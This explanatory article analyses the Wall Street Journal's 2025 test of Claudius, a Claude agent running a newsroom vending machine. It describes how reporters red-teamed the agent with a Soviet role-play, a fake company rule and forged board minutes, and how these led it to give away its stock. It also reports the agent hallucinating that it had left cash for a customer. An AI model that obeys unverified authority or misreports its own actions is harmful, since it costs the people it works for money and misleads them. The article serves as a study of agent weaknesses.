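# Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a vending machine at a loss in the Wall Street Journal newsroom

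## What Claudius was and how the newsroom shop worked

Claudius was an AI agent that ran a snack vending machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal for about three weeks in late 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that builds shops for AI agents to run, put it in charge and told it to make a profit. The Journal's reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, and the shop went more than $1,000 into the red. Joanna Stern, the paper's senior personal technology columnist, looked after the machine and described the experiment in an article on 18 December 2025, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

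### A language model with a shop to run

Claudius ran on Claude, a large language model. Such a model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what it receives. By itself it can only write, so it can suggest a price for a bag of crisps but can't change the price tag. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, which acts over many steps without anyone dictating each one. A tool is ordinary software that the model operates by writing a command in a fixed form. When Claudius wrote a search query, a program ran the search and added the results to the text the model received. When it wrote a new price for a can of soda, another program changed the price at the checkout. After each result, the model wrote its next command, and the cycle repeated.

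The software that runs such a shop can be simple. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Axel Backlund, who founded Andon Labs with Lukas Petersson, described the company's simulated vending business as a running loop with a collection of tools. For the first real shop, in Anthropic's own office, the two reused almost all of that code and replaced the simulated parts. Petersson said it took about three days to build.

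A general-purpose model becomes a shopkeeper mostly through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before any conversation begins. Stern called the newsroom's instructions detailed but quoted only one phrase, which told Claudius to "generate profits by stocking the machine with popular products" from wholesalers. Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, includes a longer excerpt from the office shop's prompt, and its central line is almost word for word the same. The office prompt also included the warning "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0", rough limits on order sizes (about ten products to a slot and about 30 of each in storage), and a note that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" would restock the machine for an hourly fee. The newsroom prompt was probably based on the office one, but it is unclear how much else it kept. Stern did the restocking at the Journal,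 so the line about hourly labour would have made little sense there.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The system prompt, customers' messages, search results and the agent's own earlier commands all have to fit in this window, and a few weeks of shopkeeping produce far more text than it can hold. Anthropic's office agent therefore had tools for keeping notes, for instance on its balances and expected cash flow, which it could look up later. Anything that dropped out of the window no longer affected what the agent did unless it had been written down. For the later office design, Backlund told Latent Space, Andon Labs split the agent into parallel branches with a separate context for each conversation and a little shared memory, though customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

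A model's scaffolding is everything engineers build around it so that it can do a job, including the prompt, tools, notes and procedures. A shop can fail because of a weakness in either the model or the scaffolding, and the two look alike to a customer. Claudius was an ordinary Claude model, with no special training for shopkeeping, inside scaffolding for a shop. In a second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had added no new defences against manipulation either. However, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's users get, though he did not specify which were missing.

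### The cabinet, the fridge and the kiosk

Stern's article describes the vending machine as an IKEA cabinet with a very large fridge on the side and a touch-screen kiosk for payment. The machine had no coils to push snacks forward, no robotics, no sensors and no locks, so anyone could open the fridge and take a drink. Customers paid on the honour system, with a makeshift security camera that Stern had bolted to the top as a backup. Stern also received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock.

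Claudius had two sources of information about its stock. Stern entered the goods coming in, and buyers recorded the goods going out when they tapped an item on the kiosk and paid by card or phone. If a reporter took a bag of crisps without tapping, the records would still list it, and Claudius would have no reason to reorder until somebody complained. The camera apparently did not help, since Stern mentions no link between it and the agent.

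Claudius could also write false statements about the physical world, and nothing in the setup would stop it from sending them. One morning Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because Claudius had told her it had left some there.

Claudius had more difficulty with people than with crisps. It dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat application, where requests for snacks and statements about company rules or who had authority over the shop all reached it as text from colleagues. A human shopkeeper who hears of an odd new company policy can ask the legal department in person. Claudius could only search the web, where a newspaper's internal rules seldom appear, or ask somebody else in Slack, who might well be in on the joke. It therefore knew only what people in the newsroom chose to tell it about the place, and this led to most of the trouble that followed.

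### From a Slack message to the shelf

Stern's article listed the agent's duties, and *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the list. Readers can use it to trace a single request, such as one for Diet Dr Pepper, a product Stern mentions.

When a colleague asked for a drink in the Slack channel, Claudius searched the web, compared sellers' prices and decided whether the drink was worth stocking. If it found a reasonable deal, it added the drink to the inventory dashboard. In the first week, Stern had to approve each purchase, but later Claudius could make single orders of up to $80 without asking. The money came out of a starting balance of $1,000. When the order arrived, Stern put the cans in the fridge and logged them. Claudius set a price that took its profit margin into account, and the price appeared on the kiosk. Colleagues could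 haggle in Slack, which Stern counted as a large part of the fun. Buyers paid at the kiosk's touchscreen, and Claudius consulted the sales records when it decided what to buy next.

Claudius ran the shop in the sense that it chose the products and the prices, while people did all the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes much the same arrangement at the company's other machines, where the agents make all the business decisions and staff help with ordering and restocking on request. At Anthropic's offices, people also reviewed the agent's purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

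Some features often attributed to Claudius are documented only for the shops in Anthropic's office. The first office agent had an email tool for writing to wholesalers, but the tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The note-keeping tools and the parallel branches also come from accounts of the office shops, as do later additions such as a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. The newsroom agent probably had most of these features, because Anthropic wrote that the Journal's reporters tested the setups from both phases of its office experiment. It cannot have been an exact copy, though, because Anthropic withheld any means of payment in the office so that the agent would always check with a person before buying, whereas the newsroom agent ended up with its $80 allowance.

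### Who took part, and why a vending machine

The project belonged to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which Graham heads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people for vulnerabilities, limitations and openings for misuse. Graham's team stress-tests each new version of Claude for the damage it might help people do. It also studies what models do when left to act by themselves. Graham told CBS News that the approach was to measure these abilities and "run as many weird experiments as possible". In Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025), he described the team's task as finding risks quickly and telling the world about them, and the magazine observed that this was good for policy and for business. Because publicity is part of the team's job, a funny failure in a national newspaper was not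 an obviously bad result for the team.

Andon Labs built the hardware, connected it to the software and handled the setup. Its founders, two Swedes who had attended the same high school, had earlier tested models for dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among their first customers. The company's aim is "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop", according to its recruiting page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. Early in 2025 the founders looked for the simplest business that an agent might manage and chose vending, at first in simulation. They then wanted a real machine but expected vandalism in a public place, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, which offered them space in its office.

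Graham gave Stern much the same reason for choosing a vending machine, describing it as "a box where things go in, things go out" and people pay. Anthropic reasoned that the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and that a small shop is a reasonable first test of this because the business is fairly simple. An agent that cannot run a small shop is unlikely to manage a larger firm.

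That inference is strongest when the agent fails because of the business itself. In the newsroom the main difficulty was the customers, and Anthropic had chosen them for that reason. Its own employees had spent months trying to trick Claudius and were losing interest, so the company looked for what it called an adversarial environment that it did not control. It found one among nearly 70 journalists, who question and persuade people for a living. Stern agreed because the idea sounded fun and there would be snacks, and the Journal got an article and a nine-minute video, Stern's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*. The reporters were red teamers, although they improvised and the formal definition of red teaming requires a systematic approach. The newsroom shop offers little evidence of how Claudius would have done with seventy people who only wanted a drink.

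### Three weeks, two versions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic publishes its report on the first office shop |
| Mid-November 2025 | Stern agrees to host a shop at the Journal |
| Opening week | The first version runs |
| After about a week | The second version takes over |
| After about three weeks | Andon Labs shuts Claudius down |
| 18 December 2025 | The Journal publishes Stern's article; Anthropic publishes its second report on the same day |

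Neither account gives the exact opening day. Stern agreed in mid-November, and the shop ran for three weeks and closed before publication, so it must have opened by about 27 November.

In the first version, Claudius worked alone and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with only a handful of Stern's colleagues in the Slack channel at first. This was an odd starting point, because Anthropic had invited the Journal to try a newer and supposedly smarter Claudius, and 3.7 Sonnet was the model from the first office shop and about nine months old by then. The most likely explanation, given in Anthropic's second report, is that the reporters were meant to test the old setup and then the new one. The opening week is therefore evidence about a model that Anthropic had already replaced in its own shops.

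The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave Claudius a supervisor, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash. Andon Labs had created the role for the office shops. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius gave little weight to the finances and tended to agree, as a helpful assistant would, when people asked for something free. So the company added another agent and prompted it "to be super capitalistic". In the office shops, at least, the supervisor was the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, with different instructions. At the Journal, the two agents discussed the day's business in a private chat that Stern could read.

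## How reporters talked Claudius into giving goods away

The Journal's reporters got Claudius to offer its goods for free three times in three weeks, twice in the first version and once in the second. Nearly all the evidence of how they did it comes from Stern, who hosted the shop and wrote about it. The full text of her Wall Street Journal article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), includes Slack messages that To Vima left out. These change the account slightly, because the agents resist in several of them. Stern gives the order of events but few dates. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people have attributed to AI systems, lists the whole episode under 18 December 2025, the day her article came out.

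### Strict with a handful of people

While only a handful of Stern's colleagues were in the Slack channel, the first version of Claudius easily turned down strange requests. It wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It declined to sell cigarettes because of age restrictions and licensing, and it had concerns about selling underwear in an office. But by the time the shop closed, Claudius had bought a PlayStation and had offered to buy cigarettes and underwear.

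Claudius was far more agreeable about ordinary snacks. When Stern suggested Chomps, a brand of beef stick, it answered within the same minute that it would definitely add them and would place the order once it had finished its research. It had promised the product before it knew the cost. The example is minor, and Stern does not date it, but it suggests that Claudius was strict about goods that looked improper and much less strict about requests in general.

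Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and in her account Claudius's defences weakened the more they negotiated with it. It is hard to tell why, because there were more people, they wrote far more text over more days, and they were trying to make the agent fail. If a few early testers asked for a PlayStation and accepted a refusal, they never tested how firm it was, so some of the early strictness may only mean that nobody had pushed yet. The first collapse suggests that persistence mattered more than numbers, since one reporter seems to have caused it nearly by herself.

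### The Soviet vending machine

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it was selling snacks to Soviet citizens in a basement at Moscow State University in 1962. The exchange lasted hours and ran to more than 140 messages. Claudius kept answering, and each answer added text to its context window. Anthropic and Andon Labs later suspected that the window had become too full for Claudius to keep track of its goals.

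Eventually Claudius posted a notice to the whole staff announcing an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" on the coming Monday, when everything in the machine would be free from noon until two o'clock. Stern describes the giveaway as a one-day event, while Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, a retelling for the website Futurism, says it lasted a few hours.

Claudius's notice presented the giveaway as an economic experiment and as research into market behaviour, not as communism. It invited staff to experience "pure supply and demand without price signals". The economics is muddled, because prices are how a market brings supply and demand together, and giving goods away shows only how much people will take for free. But shops do run promotions, so Claudius may have chosen this wording to go along with Long while still sounding like a business. Or the notice may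 have been another joke in a conversation that had been playful for hours. The Journal printed the notice but none of the 140 messages that led to it, so either explanation is possible.

Long asked Claudius to be a vending machine in Moscow in 1962, and it accepted the role. The obvious check was to compare the role with its instructions, which were to generate profits with products from wholesalers. A Moscow vending machine of that time would not have had those instructions. Customers also paid by card or phone and sent their requests over Slack, which didn't fit the story either.

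Comparing the role with the facts probably wouldn't have been enough, though, because a model can play a part without losing track of the facts. Checking the price change would have been more useful. Before it announced two free hours, Claudius could have added up what the stock had cost and worked out how the shop would earn that back. The shop's builders could also have made the checkout refuse any price below cost until a person approved it. In the first version, Stern had to approve purchases, but she describes no approval step for prices. Claudius sent those straight to the kiosk, so it could give everything away without asking anyone.

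### Whether Claudius believed it was a communist

Stern joked that Long got Claudius to embrace its communist roots. Retellings went further and described a conversion. Patterson (2025) is titled *Anthropic’s AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*, and a blogger wrote in *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* that the journalists had "converted the machine to communism". The same blogger counted the later trick with the forged board as a second conversion, although nobody in the Journal's account of that episode mentions communism. These retellings could easily lead readers to conclude that Claudius believed it was a communist, which the printed record does not support.

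The phrase conflates two ideas. Long's story was about what Claudius was, an old machine in Moscow, whereas communism is a set of political views. The notice fits neither idea. Claudius addressed it to the staff of the Wall Street Journal, so it still knew who its customers were, and it advertised the event as ultra-capitalist.

A language model produces text that fits the text it has received. After hours of talk about a Soviet vending machine, a reply in the voice of one fits well, just as a villain's speech does when someone has asked for a play. The model would produce such replies whether or not it had beliefs. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all, but even if a model believes whatever it consistently acts on, somebody would have to show that Claudius consistently acted as a Soviet machine. Stern reports no evidence of this, such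 as Claudius placing itself in Moscow when a different colleague asked for Diet Dr Pepper that afternoon, or looking for suppliers who took roubles.

Whether Claudius sincerely mistook itself for a Soviet machine or was playing along makes no difference to the accounts, since the crisps were free either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to fix the agent. If Claudius was sincerely mistaken, its builders could have helped by giving it better information about where it was. If it was playing along, it already had that information, and the problem was that nothing separated the role-play from its real pricing decisions. Claudius used the same model, working from the same conversation, to write both its dialogue and its pricing commands, so a decision it made in character could take effect at the kiosk.

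Claudius's farewell message calls for the same caution. When Andon Labs shut the shop down, Claudius wrote that its biggest dream would be to prove "that a digital agent can build something meaningful with humans". This differs from its earlier description of itself as a Soviet vending machine, although by then Claudius ran on another model. But the message is no better evidence that Claudius had a dream than the notice is that it was a communist, because people were saying goodbye and Claudius wrote the sort of thing people say then.

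### A rule that did not exist

Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Stern describes the rule as clearly fake. Claudius obeyed, and all the prices on the machine fell to zero.

This was a worse concession than the Monday promotion, which made goods free for only two hours and could cost the shop no more than the stock on its shelves. Barry's version had no end time, and Claudius kept buying goods while its prices were zero, so each new delivery could add to the loss.

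In the Journal's own account, the demand for free goods did not follow from the confidentiality rule. If the Journal really had such a rule and Claudius had broken it, Claudius should have stopped naming people, and perhaps deleted a message or apologised, but the breach had no bearing on prices. Claudius could have noticed this from the conversation alone. Wilkins instead says that a staff member persuaded Claudius that charging for goods was itself against Journal policy, which would at least make the argument coherent.

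When someone cites a rule, the natural check is to ask for its text and find out who issued it. Barry worked in data journalism and had no evident authority over a vending machine. Claudius could not visit the legal department, but it could have asked Stern, who had been approving its purchases all week. Andon Labs would have been a safer choice, because Stern was enjoying the experiment. While it waited for an answer, Claudius could have stopped the supposed offence without changing its prices.

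Barry's approach may have worked partly because Claudius took rules seriously. It had earlier refused to stock cigarettes, citing age restrictions and licensing. An agent that takes rules seriously but can't tell real ones from invented ones will obey both, and giving in to a compliance complaint can even look prudent. This is a guess. Claudius had already announced free goods once before Barry came along, so there is no way to know whether an invented rule would have worked if it hadn't. Stern also gives no message count for Barry, so it is unclear whether an invented rule takes less effort than an invented identity.

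### The second version and its boss

By the end of the first week, Claudius had also approved several purchases that a snack shop doesn't need, and its balance was well below zero. The newsroom then moved to the second version, which Anthropic had designed after similar trouble in its own offices. The change added Seymour Cash as an AI supervisor and, through the $80 allowance, removed the human check on small purchases. There was still no human check on prices.

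In its private chat with Claudius, Seymour wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and now needed to wait for sales and monitor revenue. Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special orders. Stern writes that this worked "for a while" but does not say how long. The second version ran for only about two weeks in total.

It is unclear whether the supervisor caused this spell of discipline, because the underlying model changed at the same time. The first version had also been strict in its early days, without a boss, so the reporters may just have needed time to come up with something new. The second version may also have started with a much emptier context window, though Stern does not mention whether the old conversations carried over. To find out what Seymour contributed, somebody would have had to run Sonnet 4.5 by itself in the same newsroom, and there is no sign that anyone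 did.

### The forged board

Long came back and showed Claudius a PDF purporting to prove that the business was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware. Such a company can make a profit, but its charter also commits it to a wider purpose, which in this case included "fun, joy and excitement among employees of The Wall Street Journal". She also wrote minutes for a board meeting that never took place, naming people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve things and temporarily halted all for-profit vending.

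The charter undermined Claudius's profit goal, and the minutes removed the supervisor meant to enforce it. The minutes were more dangerous because they contained an order. Even taken at face value, the charter required little, since a public-benefit corporation can still charge for its goods and a mission that includes fun can include other goals.

Stern thought it obvious that an AI had generated the document, and Claudius was suspicious too. It told Seymour that Long had posted what looked like fabricated minutes, and called them an apparent attempt at fraud. It also listed their main assertions, including a meeting at noon that day and a compliance investigation with outside lawyers. Seymour told Claudius to demand that Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and to publicly call the minutes fabricated if she could not. Seymour also wrote that its authority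 stood until somebody proved otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* says both agents accepted the resolution "without question", but these messages contradict that.

Both agents still gave in. Seymour went into what Stern calls a tailspin, talked things through with Claudius and accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. The Journal did not print those messages. Perhaps one of the four colleagues vouched for the meeting, in which case Seymour carried out its check but the check was a poor one. Or perhaps the two agents argued themselves out of a correct conclusion with no further help, in which case Seymour abandoned the check before getting an answer.

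Seymour's check was poor in any case, because asking for verification from an "actual board member" assumed that there was a board. It named Rob, Ashley, Caitlin and Joanna, two of whom were presumably Barry and Stern. It probably took the names from the minutes, since it had no other obvious source for a list of directors. If so, whoever forged the minutes had also chosen who could verify them. Seymour would have accepted confirmation from any one of the four, and all of them apparently worked in the newsroom, where colleagues had spent weeks trying to get free snacks.

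Logan Graham, who called the reporters the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. The messages the Journal printed give his claim some support. The second version recognised a forgery, which the first version failed to do with Barry's rule, as far as the printed messages show, but it was no better at acting on what it had recognised.

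This time, Long claimed that certain people were directors and that directors can overrule a chief executive. Directors of ordinary companies can do so, which may be why the claim persuaded the agents. The agents could have checked outside Slack whether these people were directors, because Delaware keeps a public register in which anyone can look up a company's name. Asking Andon Labs would have been better still, though Stern does not mention whether the agents could reach the company directly. Claudius had struggled with similar claims before. Anthropic reported that, in its own office, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted a certain way.

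Seymour's authority came from the instructions and permissions that the shop's builders had given the agent, not from a board, and Stern reports no change to those instructions or permissions on the day of the coup. The minutes were only text in a chat, and they had an effect because two agents began to follow them. Checkout software with a minimum price would still have charged for the crisps.

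## What Claudius bought and how much it lost

While the reporters were talking its prices down, Claudius was also buying things that few snack shops sell. Stern names three that reached the newsroom: a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish (a small, brightly coloured aquarium fish) and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. Claudius gave all three away almost at once. The other strange goods in her article were only offered, as far as Stern reports.

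| Item | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | It arrived, Claudius gave it away, and the newsroom returned it | "Marketing purposes" |
| Live betta fish | It arrived, Claudius gave it away, and it stayed in the newsroom | Staff morale |
| Manischewitz wine | It arrived and Claudius gave it away | Probably a holiday |
| Stun guns, pepper spray | Claudius offered to buy them | None reported |
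| Cigarettes, underwear | Claudius offered to buy them, despite its earlier objections | None reported |
| Fresh emu eggs | Claudius almost obtained them | None reported |

### Reasons that sounded like business

Stern writes that somebody talked Claudius into buying the PlayStation, but she doesn't identify the person or print the conversation. The only part of the argument she reports is the phrase "marketing purposes". Shops do spend money on prizes and promotions, but a PlayStation 5 cost about $500 in American shops at the time. If Claudius made a dollar on each snack, it would have needed about 500 extra sales to cover that. Claudius also approved the purchase around the time its prices fell to zero, and attracting more customers to a shop with free goods only increases the loss.

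Patterson, drawing on the Journal's article and video, describes the fish as part of a morale initiative. He also mentions "religious items to mark holidays", which probably means the wine, since many Jewish families drink Manischewitz at festivals. An office manager might buy either for the same reason, but Claudius was told to make a profit, and good morale in the newsroom benefits the Journal rather than the shop.

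The agent had earlier refused cigarettes because of age restrictions and licensing, which apply equally to wine. Either it had stopped applying such rules by then or it had never applied them consistently. Stern quotes no message about the wine that shows which.

The offers are weaker evidence than the purchases. An offer was only a Slack message, and Claudius made promises easily, as it had with Stern's beef sticks. Stern doesn't explain why no stun guns arrived. She may have refused to approve them, the colleague who asked may have dropped the joke, or Claudius may have found no seller. If a person stopped the order, the human check worked, and the episode would look a little better than it usually does. Stern mentions the emu eggs only once, in brackets, as something her colleagues and Claudius nearly got.

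### The cash beside the machine

Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for money that could not have been there. Customers paid by card or phone, so the shop had no evident source of cash, and Claudius had no way to put an object anywhere. Stern doesn't explain what the money was for. A refund is the obvious guess, since shops seldom have another reason to give a customer cash.

AI researchers call a confident statement with no basis in fact a hallucination. Patterson reports another from the newsroom, in which Claudius offered to deliver snacks to people's desks. Both are ordinary things for a human shopkeeper to do, and the human-written text that a model learns from includes many examples. This is a plausible cause of the hallucinations, but nobody has published an analysis of these messages.

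It is unclear whether Claudius was lying. Andon Labs wrote of its other machines that deception is hard to tell apart from hallucination and forgetfulness, and judged that most of its agents' false statements were unintentional. Often the correct information had dropped out of the agent's context window, or the agent had failed to check its claim with a tool. Claudius apparently had no tool for looking at the newsroom machine, but it could have worked out from the tools it did have that it could not leave cash.

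The message added nothing to the shop's losses because there was no cash to lose, but it limits how far anyone can trust Claudius's own account of the business. Without a separate record, Claudius saying it had paid out money didn't prove that it had.

### Who placed the orders

In the first version, each purchase needed Stern's approval as well as Claudius's. Stern writes that Claudius "approved the purchase" of the console, the fish and the wine, which makes it sound as if the agent's approval was enough.

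The first version of Claudius bought the PlayStation. Stern describes the purchase alongside the week's other disasters, before the switch to a new model and boss. She presumably approved it herself, although she never says so. The second version could not have bought the console without approval either, because it cost about six times the $80 limit. The fish and the wine may well have cost less than $80 an order, in which case the second version could have bought them without asking anyone.

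The published newsroom rules cover approving an order but not paying for it, and no account identifies who entered the card details for the PlayStation. Arrangements elsewhere suggest that a person did. In August 2025, about three months before the newsroom shop opened, Andon Labs reported that its machines still required a human for the final purchasing step. Anthropic's later office agent also could not pay for anything by itself. If the first newsroom version worked the same way, Claudius proposed the console and at least one person agreed to it and paid.

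The second version is harder to reconcile with those accounts. Stern writes that it "got autonomy" to make orders of up to $80. This could mean that Claudius checked out on websites by itself, or that Andon Labs' staff paid for its small orders without reviewing them. In June 2026 Backlund told Latent Space that the office agents could buy from Amazon by themselves through "computer use", in which the model operates a computer's screen and controls much as a person would. He said Claudius once finished a checkout before it read a message from Seymour telling it to leave the purchase alone. He didn't say when the agents gained this ability, so it is unclear whether the newsroom agent already had it.

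The PlayStation is therefore poor evidence of how an AI agent acts with sole control of a bank account, but it is good evidence about the agent's judgement, because Claudius had to think the console was worth buying, or at least worth agreeing to, before anyone could approve it.

A human approver in Stern's position has little reason to be strict. She had agreed to host a test of what Claudius would do, and refusing its strangest ideas would have spoiled the test. Nothing suggests that the money was hers. At another Andon Labs machine, where the company itself controlled the last step, human approval prevented an order for MacBooks that an agent had agreed to resell for $5 each.

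Even a strict approver would have addressed only half of the problem, because no one had to approve giveaways. A shop that buys a console for $500 can resell it for most of that price, so most of the loss came when Claudius gave the console away. The crisps were also sensible purchases, and the shop lost money on them only once they became free.

### More than $1,000, or hundreds

The Wall Street Journal published two figures for the loss in one article. The headline includes "It Lost Hundreds of Dollars", while Stern wrote that Claudius was "more than $1,000 in the red" after the console, the fish and the wine had arrived.

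The returned PlayStation may account for the difference. Stern mentions the return in brackets directly after the larger figure, as though it qualified that figure. If the shop had lost $1,100 and got $500 back for the console, its loss would have been $600, which matches the headline. This inference depends on three things Stern doesn't report: that the larger figure included the console, that the refund went to the shop's account, and that the second version lost little or nothing more. The headline may instead be less precise than the text. Stern also doesn't explain how the newsroom returned a console that Claudius had already given away.

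The phrase "in the red" causes a second difficulty because it can mean two things, and Claudius began with $1,000. It usually describes an account below zero, and Wilkins took it that way, writing that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt. If so, the shop had paid out over $2,000 more than it took in. But the phrase can also mean that a business has made a loss, in which case Claudius had lost a little more than its starting money and its account was only slightly overdrawn.

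A rough estimate slightly favours the smaller loss. Suppose the console cost $500, the fish and wine came to $100 together, and each snack cost the shop $1. A loss of $1,000 then leaves $400 for free snacks, or about six for each of the 70 journalists. A loss of $2,000 leaves $1,400, or 20 each, which is a lot for about a week from one cabinet and one fridge. But these prices are all assumptions, and Stern also mentions loading "whatever weird items showed up", some of which may have been expensive. The estimate also leaves out sales income, delivery charges and anything people took from the unlocked fridge without paying.

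On either reading, the balance fell below zero, yet the newsroom shop traded for about two more weeks. The agent running Anthropic's first office shop was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Either Claudius's instructions lacked this warning or nobody enforced it. Somebody must have covered the shortfall, because sellers had to be paid, but no account identifies who.

There is also no figure for those last two weeks. Patterson dates the loss of more than $1,000 to the end of the first phase, which matches the order of events in Stern's article. Wilkins puts the debt of about $1,000 at the end of the whole experiment. If both were right, the second version roughly broke even, but Wilkins was retelling the Journal's story and probably moved its only figure to the end. Seymour brought back paid sales for a while, which should have helped, but the forged board minutes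 then made everything free again. The $80 limit applied to single orders, and Stern mentions no limit on the total. Thirteen orders at the maximum would have come to $1,040, more than the shop's starting balance.

None of the Journal, Anthropic or Andon Labs appears to have published a ledger, which would settle most of this, or even a closing balance. The profit chart in Anthropic's second report combines all the project's locations and labels only San Francisco, New York and London, so a reader can't pick out the Journal's machine or tell whether the chart includes it.

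At a hypothetical profit of $1 per snack, Claudius would have needed 1,000 sales to recover $1,000, or about 14 for each of its 70 customers. The second version had roughly ten working days, so it would have had to sell 100 snacks a day, and the average journalist would have had to buy seven a week at full price. A $500 refund for the PlayStation would have reduced the sales needed to 500.

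## How the story was reported and disputed

Joanna Stern took part in the newsroom experiment and wrote the only detailed account of it. Nearly everything other outlets published about the newsroom is based on her article and video, so those reports do not independently confirm what happened.

### What one newsroom can establish

Stern's article is like a medical case report, which describes a single patient. It shows that a Claude agent with these tools and permissions can end up giving away its stock, and roughly how that happens, but not how often. There are good reasons to believe her on both points. The Journal printed some of the Slack messages, and Anthropic, which had good reason to correct an unfair account, sent its own readers to her article on the day it came out.

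She describes three successful attempts, by two reporters, but doesn't report how many failed, so her article can't show how often such attempts would succeed. The success rate would be 50% if the newsroom made six serious attempts in three weeks, but 1% if it made 300. The agent would be much easier to persuade in the first case, but the fridge would have been equally empty in both, because each success made goods free for everyone, not just for the reporter who had argued for it.

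For the same reason, a low failure rate would not make such a shop safe. If each of 70 customers independently had a 1 per cent chance of talking the agent into a general giveaway, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true figure for ordinary customers may be far lower, because most would not forge board minutes to get a free drink. Measuring it would have required running the same agent in an office whose staff only wanted snacks. People fall for forged documents too, so without a trial of a human shopkeeper with the same reporters, it is unclear how much of the failure was peculiar to AI.

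The choice of story matters as well as the choice of customers. Anthropic picked people who would push hard, and the Journal's page for Stern's video lists it in a series of "creative and humorous videos" about technology. A shop that earned $60 without incident would have provided little material for a nine-minute video.

### Greece, Spain, Ukraine, Italy

The story spread within days, mostly as comedy. To Vima republished Stern's article in Greece without adding any reporting. Alvy (2025) covered the story on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos on 19 December, in a post filed under humour and titled *Cuando los humanos se enfrentan a una máquina dispensadora equipada con IA*. Alvy treats it as a story of *picaresca*, the cunning of rogues who live by their wits, and concludes that the AI should not be left in charge of a business. Alvy attributes the damage to a team of technology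 journalists, but the two reporters who did it worked in investigations and data.

Anthropic was not selling Claudius, and it wanted the reporters to find the agent's flaws. Stern told her readers that Claudius would not be coming to their offices soon. But AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine*, a news round-up for the advertising trade, treated Claudius as a product that Anthropic had lent to reviewers before fixing its flaws.

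The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore recalled the episode in April 2026, when Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. In his article on the opening, *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence, opens*, Saporiti reminded readers of the "socialist" vending machine and wrote that the journalists had persuaded it to start a sort of socialist revolution.

Saporiti at least uses quotation marks and "sort of" to signal a figure of speech, while Patterson's headline describes a machine turning communist without any such qualification. Neither writer adds any evidence that Claudius held political beliefs.

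### The wrong model and the missing profit

Two other errors change what the episode is evidence for. A caption to Wilkins's article for Futurism called the agent "Anthropic's most advanced AI model", and the text presented the trial as a test of the latest Claude. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua's *Anthropic's new advanced AI tried to run a vending machine* repeated his headline almost word for word. The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had replaced in its own shops months before. The second ran on Sonnet 4.5, which was recent, but Anthropic released the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The mistake is understandable because Stern wrote that Anthropic had offered the Journal a newer and supposedly smarter Claudius, and only the model names further down show that the newsroom began with the old one.

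Wilkins also introduced Claudius and its supervisor together, as though both had been there from the first day. This hides the change of model, so the return to charging for snacks looks like the supervisor's work alone. He concluded that an AI agent making anybody a lot of money "remains a fantasy". But the PlayStation and the reported loss of more than $1,000 came from the old model, so they are weak evidence about what the best models of December 2025 could do. Still, the newer model also gave everything away.

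Some coverage made the second version of the setup look better than it was. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, a summary of the coverage, the supervisor "briefly returned the vending business to profit". Stern wrote only that the second version worked for a while and that Claudius went back to refusing price cuts. She gave no sales figures for those days. A few of them may have been profitable, but nothing published shows it, and the experiment ended with free goods and no surplus.

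The claim of a profit probably came from Anthropic's second report, which appeared on the same day as Stern's article and described better results at the company's own offices. Anyone summarising the two together could easily attribute the improvement to the newsroom. The Decoder, a German technology site, distinguished between them, reporting first the newsroom's loss and then the better results at Anthropic.

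Stern paraphrased Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, as saying that even this chaos represented enormous progress. Wilkins, though a careful reader of Stern, slightly distorted this by putting "enormous progress" in quotation marks as Graham's own words.

### Incident 1313

The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 1313*, with Anthropic as the alleged developer of the system, and the Journal and Andon Labs as both its alleged deployers and the parties it harmed. The entry, edited by Daniel Atherton, relies only on Stern's article. It is a useful record that the failure was reported, but it doesn't independently confirm the failure, so treating the entry and the article as separate sources would count the same evidence twice.

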